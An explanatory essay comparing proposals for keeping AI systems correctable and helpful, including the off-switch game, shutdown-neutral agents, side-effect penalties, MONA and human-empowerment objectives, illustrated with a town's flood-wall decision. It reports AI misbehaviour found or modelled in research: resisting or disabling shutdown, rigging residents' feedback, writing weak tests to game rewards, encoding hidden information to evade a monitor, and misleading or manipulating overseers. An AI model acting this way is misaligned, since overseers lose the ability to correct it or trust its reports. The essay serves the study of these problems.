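Residents will also want to restart the chain when they learn something or find a mistake in it. Suppose the AI knows Ruth will restart hers in year three. If she reads only friendly newspaper columns until then, her chain will end with somebody who rates the AI's plan 1.0. Otherwise, it will end with somebody who rates the plan 0.8. The AI can therefore gain 0.2 by choosing her newspaper. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running.

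If the AI cares only about the verdict from year zero, it has no reason to influence Ruth's new chain, but it has a reason to stop her from starting one. Everitt and colleagues count stopping her as tampering too. The AI could instead follow the current chain each year and plan as if nobody would ever restart it. It would have no reason to steer or prevent the restart, but it also wouldn't prepare for what Ruth might learn. Each new chain would also begin with a Ruth whom the AI had already changed by accident.

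## What else can an AI do when it cannot give people what they want?

An AI that backs up relies on predictions of what people will ask for years from now, and designers have to keep the AI from influencing those predictions. Other designs rely less on such predictions, and some don't use them.

An example helps to compare these options. In year two, a strip of meadow beside a town's river comes up for sale. It is the only land where a flood wall could be built, and a warehouse firm will buy it if the town's AI doesn't. In year ten, after a wet winter, the residents ask for a flood wall. If the firm has built on the meadow by then and refuses to sell, the AI can no longer give them one.

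An AI that backs up would ideally foresee the request in year zero and drop the futures in which the firm gets the meadow. If it fails to foresee the request, backing up in year ten won't recover the land, and the AI can only look for substitutes, such as pumps in the cellars. No other design can recover the land at that point either. The designs differ in whether the AI would have bought the meadow, and in what people can do about the AI if it didn't.

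### Asking before it acts

The AI could tell people what it is about to do and let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to allow this. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

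The robot wants whatever is best for the human. If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative:

value of acting at once = average of U

value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

incentive to wait = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

Suppose the town's AI is considering spending the town's savings on the meadow. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the purchase is worth 6 to the residents and a 30% chance that it is worth −10, because they may need the money for something more urgent. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, because the residents would stop the purchase in the bad case. The incentive to wait is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3.0.

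Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof depends on the robot learning something about U from the human's decision. A robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, because lightning would switch it off whether its plan was good or bad.

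The incentive shrinks as the AI becomes surer that the meadow is a good purchase. It falls to 0.1 when the AI is 99% sure and to zero when it is certain. This is a problem if people sometimes make mistakes. An AI that is 70% sure should still ask Ruth as long as she is wrong less than about 42% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should ask only if she is wrong less than about 1.7% of the time. Above these error rates, the AI expects to do better by buying the meadow without asking her.

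Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But an overconfident AI would treat Ruth the same way.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did calculations for a version of the game where the robot gets a rough reading of what the human wants, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which analyses the same game using other game-theory tools, calls this a fine balance.

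An AI that plans by predicting people has another reason not to ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. The AI in Christiano's proposal has another source, its predictions of what people would say, so it gains less from asking Ruth as it gets better at predicting her answers.

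If the AI asks about the meadow, the residents of year two must answer without having seen the wet winter of year ten. They may refuse, and the AI would then let the firm have the land. So this design allows an AI to gather resources but gives people a veto, which they may use badly.

The robot in the game also has no reason to mislead anyone, since its goal is a high U rather than a high rating. This assumes that U is fixed. If the AI treats whatever the residents want after ten years of advertisements as the true U, it again has a reason to choose the "persuade" plan.

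An off switch can also fail in ways that this small game leaves out. An AI might influence whether anybody presses the switch, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) models such cases as "shutdown games". He finds that an AI can't harm its overseer if the AI is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. The residents of the persuaded town probably wouldn't be vigilant, because contented people have little reason to watch an AI closely.

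### An AI that doesn't care how long it runs

Under the simple rule for backing up, the town's AI would resist being switched off, because it could meet more wishes if it kept running. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer ten years with a flood wall to ten years without one, but it wouldn't prefer either to a future in which somebody turns it off in year three.

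Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley wants agents to have gaps in their preferences rather than ordinary indifference. If an agent valued running for three years and running for ten exactly equally, one extra coin in the ten-year future would make it prefer that future and give it a reason to avoid the switch. His example of a gap is someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single score can't explain all three choices. Thornley's agents have a much wider gap, because no improvement, however large, makes them prefer one running time to another.

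He proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each running time is. In an example with invented values, the AI can spend some of its resources on disabling its off switch:

| Plan | Value if it runs 5 years | Value if it runs 10 years | Chance of running 10 years | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 8 | 50% | 5.5 |
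| Pay to disable the switch | 2 | 7 | 95% | 6.75 |

An ordinary agent would disable the switch. Thornley's agent acts as though it couldn't affect the chances in the fourth column. It compares 3 with 2 and 8 with 7, and leaves the switch alone.

Thornley trains such agents by giving them less reward when they keep choosing the same running time. Because they can't remember their earlier choices, the best they can do is choose at random. He and his co-authors found that this worked well in reinforcement-learning agents, though these were far simpler than any AI that could run a town.

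Some critics might worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences could make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free, and that it might then fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but his reply only requires that it be possible.

He presents the idea as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to make an AI want what people want and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. It should work even for an agent that wants only paperclips. For the same reason, it does little to get the residents their flood wall. The agent would still gather resources, and might still run a persuasion campaign, if this served its goals at a given running time. It might also neglect its own upkeep, because it would have little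 reason to spend money keeping floodwater out of its server room just to run longer.

But designers could combine the idea with backing up. The AI would then compare only futures in which it ran equally long, so it would no longer have a reason to give anything up for extra years in which to meet people's wishes.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Another approach rewards an AI for staying able to do whatever people might ask of it next. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, designed such a reward to discourage accidental damage. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can't later put flowers in the vase, so it loses some of the reward.

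In a simplified form, the reward is:

reward for later tasks = β × average over tasks i of γ^(nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of steps the AI would need to complete task i from its present situation. The discount rate γ gives quick tasks more weight than slow ones and impossible tasks no weight. The number β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible state of the world as an equally likely goal, so the AI doesn't need to predict what anyone will want.

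A simpler method would reward the AI for being able to return to its starting point. But a robot cook has to break eggs to make an omelette. Once it has broken them, it has lost that reward, and setting fire to the kitchen would not reduce the reward any further. The reward for later tasks would fall much more after a fire than after breaking eggs, because the fire makes many more tasks impossible.

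This reward also gives the AI a reason to interfere with people. In another example, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a customer. Once she eats it, no later task can involve that sushi, so the AI takes the dish away before she can eat it. In the town, residents who water their gardens use up water that a later task might need, so the AI would have a reason to stop them.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the AI with a baseline, such as doing nothing. In a world without chance, the AI then gets the following credit for each task:

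credit for task i = the smaller of γ^(nᵢ) and γ^(n′ᵢ)

Here n′ᵢ is the number of steps the task would take if the AI had followed the baseline so far. The customer eats the sushi by default, so the AI gets no credit for keeping it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, the AI cannot earn more of this reward than it would by following the baseline.

The tests used small grid worlds. An agent with no extra reward left the sushi alone but broke the vase, and in another test it pushed a box into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state spared the vase but still cornered the box, because every route past the box made that state unreachable. An agent rewarded for being able to do later tasks avoided both problems, but without a baseline it took the sushi every time. With a baseline, it left the sushi alone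 and still avoided breaking the vase or cornering the box.

Those agents calculated the reward exactly, which quickly becomes impractical as a world grows. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, agents interfered an average of 0.64 times per attempt without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. In the largest puzzle, agents with the estimated reward caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

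The baseline also removes the AI's reason to gather resources, which matters more for the town than it did for the sushi. Suppose the ten wishes of year ten are the later tasks, and the time each one takes doesn't matter. Without a baseline, "gather" scores 0.8 and "idle" scores 0.3, as they did under the rule for backing up. If idle is the baseline, both plans score 0.3, because the AI gets no credit for the five costly wishes, which would be impossible by default. The AI doesn't buy the meadow, because the warehouse firm would have bought it anyway. Without the baseline, the AI would buy the meadow, but it would also have a reason to stop residents from using the land in ways that interfered with later tasks.

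If the town already owned the meadow, the baseline would give the AI a reason not to sell it. Whether that reason lasts depends on when the comparison starts. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow over a vase. If the baseline restarts at every step, a broken vase becomes the default result once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had followed the baseline from the beginning. Under that comparison, an AI that had agreed to sell the meadow would still have a reason to cancel the sale while it could.

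Someone also has to choose the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues leave to future work. For an AI that already runs a town, "doing nothing" might mean that the clinic closes. The AI could then close the clinic itself without losing credit for tasks that depend on the clinic.

Chance creates another difficulty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will knock over the vase. The AI should leave the visitor alone if that happens, but it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. To get this right, the AI would have to know what would have happened on this occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to give it that knowledge outside a simulation.

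This reward gives the AI no reason to change people's wishes, because its list of tasks doesn't depend on those wishes. Talking residents out of a flood wall wouldn't remove the wall from the list. But if the AI's current task is to satisfy the residents, it could still have a reason to manipulate them.

### Looking one step ahead

In *MONA*, the planning ahead is left to people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the problem that an AI trained over many steps can learn a plan that gets a high reward and that nobody would approve of if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because later rewards count in an action's favour. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the AI only on this:

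reward for an action = its immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later

The overseer can be a person, a group or another model, and can take as long as necessary to make the estimate. But the estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to. Otherwise, a plan that fooled people several steps later would earn a reward.

Suppose the meadow costs 3 now, and there is a 50% chance that the town will need a flood wall in year ten, when the wall would be worth 10. An AI that planned ahead would value the purchase at 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 and buy the meadow. An AI trained with MONA learns from the town council's estimate instead. If the council puts the chance of needing a wall at 20%, the purchase gets a reward of 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and the AI learns not to buy the meadow.

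Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It received a reward for writing correct tests and another if its program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that poor programs passed them and earned high rewards. With MONA it earned lower rewards, but its programs did much better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

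In the second setting, a language model reviewed loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes in code and use it in the final decision. In the third setting, an agent in a grid world learned to block a camera with one object so it could score twice with others. MONA prevented the unwanted plan in each setting without any extra ability to detect it.

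The first two settings had only two steps, far fewer than a ten-year plan would have. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the overseer's foresight didn't have to be very accurate, but that multi-step cheating could return if the overseer's approval depended on results.

The MONA paper uses a causal influence diagram to explain why the method works. An AI trained with MONA has a reason to control the immediate reward and approval for each action, but not any later state or reward. So when it chooses whether to run an advertisement in year one, the contentment of residents in year ten doesn't add to its reward.

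The AI still has a reason to manipulate whoever approves its next step. It could give the council a misleading presentation about the meadow and earn a high reward straight away. The council may find one presentation easier to check than a ten-year campaign, but MONA doesn't include a way to check it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better oversight methods. They add that other parts of a model's training could give it a tendency to manipulate people.

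The drawback is that the AI can't learn good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder and realised only later that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems with much greater abilities than those that existed when they published it. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because those could do only limited harm.

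The town faces the problem that Wei Dai pointed out with AIs that defer to their users. A competitor can exploit whatever the council fails to understand. The residents can change direction at every step, but by year ten they may have lost good options without knowing they had them.

### Giving people more power

The council might not need to foresee a flood if the AI valued the meadow for everything people could do with it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that tries to increase people's ability to get whatever they might want, without ever trying to learn what anyone wants. They revised their measure of this ability in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

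For every goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that she would reach it if she tried, reduced a little for delay. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham favour, her power is:

power = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(g)²

Somebody who can certainly get any one of eight things has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring each probability gives extra weight to reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

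If the ten wishes in the town were the only possible goals, a resident would have 3 bits of power under gather, about 1.6 under idle and 0 under persuade. The persuasion campaign doesn't help the AI, because the sum still includes the wishes people gave up. Own-future preference has no effect either, because nobody rates anything.

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those who have little:

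total power = −log₂ of the sum over people h of 2^(−power of h)

Two residents with 2 bits each have a total of 1. If the AI gave one of them 4 bits and left the other with none, the total would fall to about −0.1. In this version of the formula, the AI can't make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two things by giving any amount of power to one neighbour who already has such a choice. The full measure also adds up power over time, with a penalty for letting it fall very low in any period. The AI favours actions that raise the measure but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has left out something important.

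In their 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a simulated human in a small grid world with a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square on the other side, but the robot didn't know this. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can be helpful without guessing a person's goal, at least when there is only one person, so opening a door takes nothing away from anyone else.

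The 2026 paper proves results about simple situations and leaves larger tests to later work. One proof concerns how many options the AI should offer. People make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, so the AI stops adding options when the extra mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice. For a person with a particular level of accuracy (β = 2 in the paper's model), the best number is about six.

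Another proof covers asking for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys immediately, her ability to get what she wants is about 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again when her answers differ, her ability rises to about 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the delay. An AI with this objective would therefore check before doing something irreversible, such as selling the meadow, but it would eventually obey.

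The AI wouldn't always let people get rid of it, though. In a model where a person can pause or destroy the AI, Heitzig and Potham find that it usually disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use either button or the AI's help is worth too much. So people may have less control over an AI that believes it is more useful.

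Heitzig and Potham list other possible problems. The AI might do research that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it is helping. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. For example, if residents would share water only when they thought their neighbours were sharing too, the AI might have a reason to tell everyone that their neighbours already were. And if its model of people is too optimistic, it may think they have choices they could never really use.

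Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases total human power by their measure. That is a weak defence of disabling the destroy button, because residents who want to destroy the AI may think it has misjudged how much power they have, and the AI would be using the measure they dispute to overrule them.

The AI would probably buy the meadow if the land opened up more possibilities than spending the same money elsewhere would. It wouldn't have to predict what residents would request in the wet winter, because a flood wall is one of the many things they might want. But it would also count a racetrack and a rubbish dump as possibilities, so it might spend the town's money on options nobody cares about. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could give more weight to goals people seem to have. This would make it more useful, but its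 learning would have to be uninfluenceable, or it could raise its score by changing those goals.

### The flood wall under each design

The answers about the meadow assume that each design works as its inventors intend.

| Design | How people can change course | Would the AI buy the meadow in year two? | Reason to manipulate people | When it can't build the wall in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
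| Backing up | The AI drops bad futures before it acts, using wishes it predicts | Yes, if it foresees the request | Strong if inhabitants score their own future, weaker with decoupled feedback | It plans again from year ten |
| Asking first | People can stop an action while the AI is unsure enough to ask | Yes, if it expects a benefit and residents agree | None if what is good for people is fixed | It proposes something else and waits |
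| Not caring how long it runs | People can turn it off | Depends on its other goals | None worth paying for just to run longer, but its other goals may supply one | It lets people turn it off |
| Keeping later tasks possible, with a baseline | The AI avoids closing off what would be possible by default | No, because the firm gets the meadow by default | None from this reward, but the current task may supply one | It protects the default options that remain |
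| MONA | People judge each step before seeing its results | Only if the overseer sees the need | To win approval for the next step | It takes the next step that the overseer favours |
| Increasing people's power | People can usually pause the AI but not destroy it | Yes, if the land adds enough possibilities | None to change their wishes, some to mislead them about one another | It offers a manageable number of other options |
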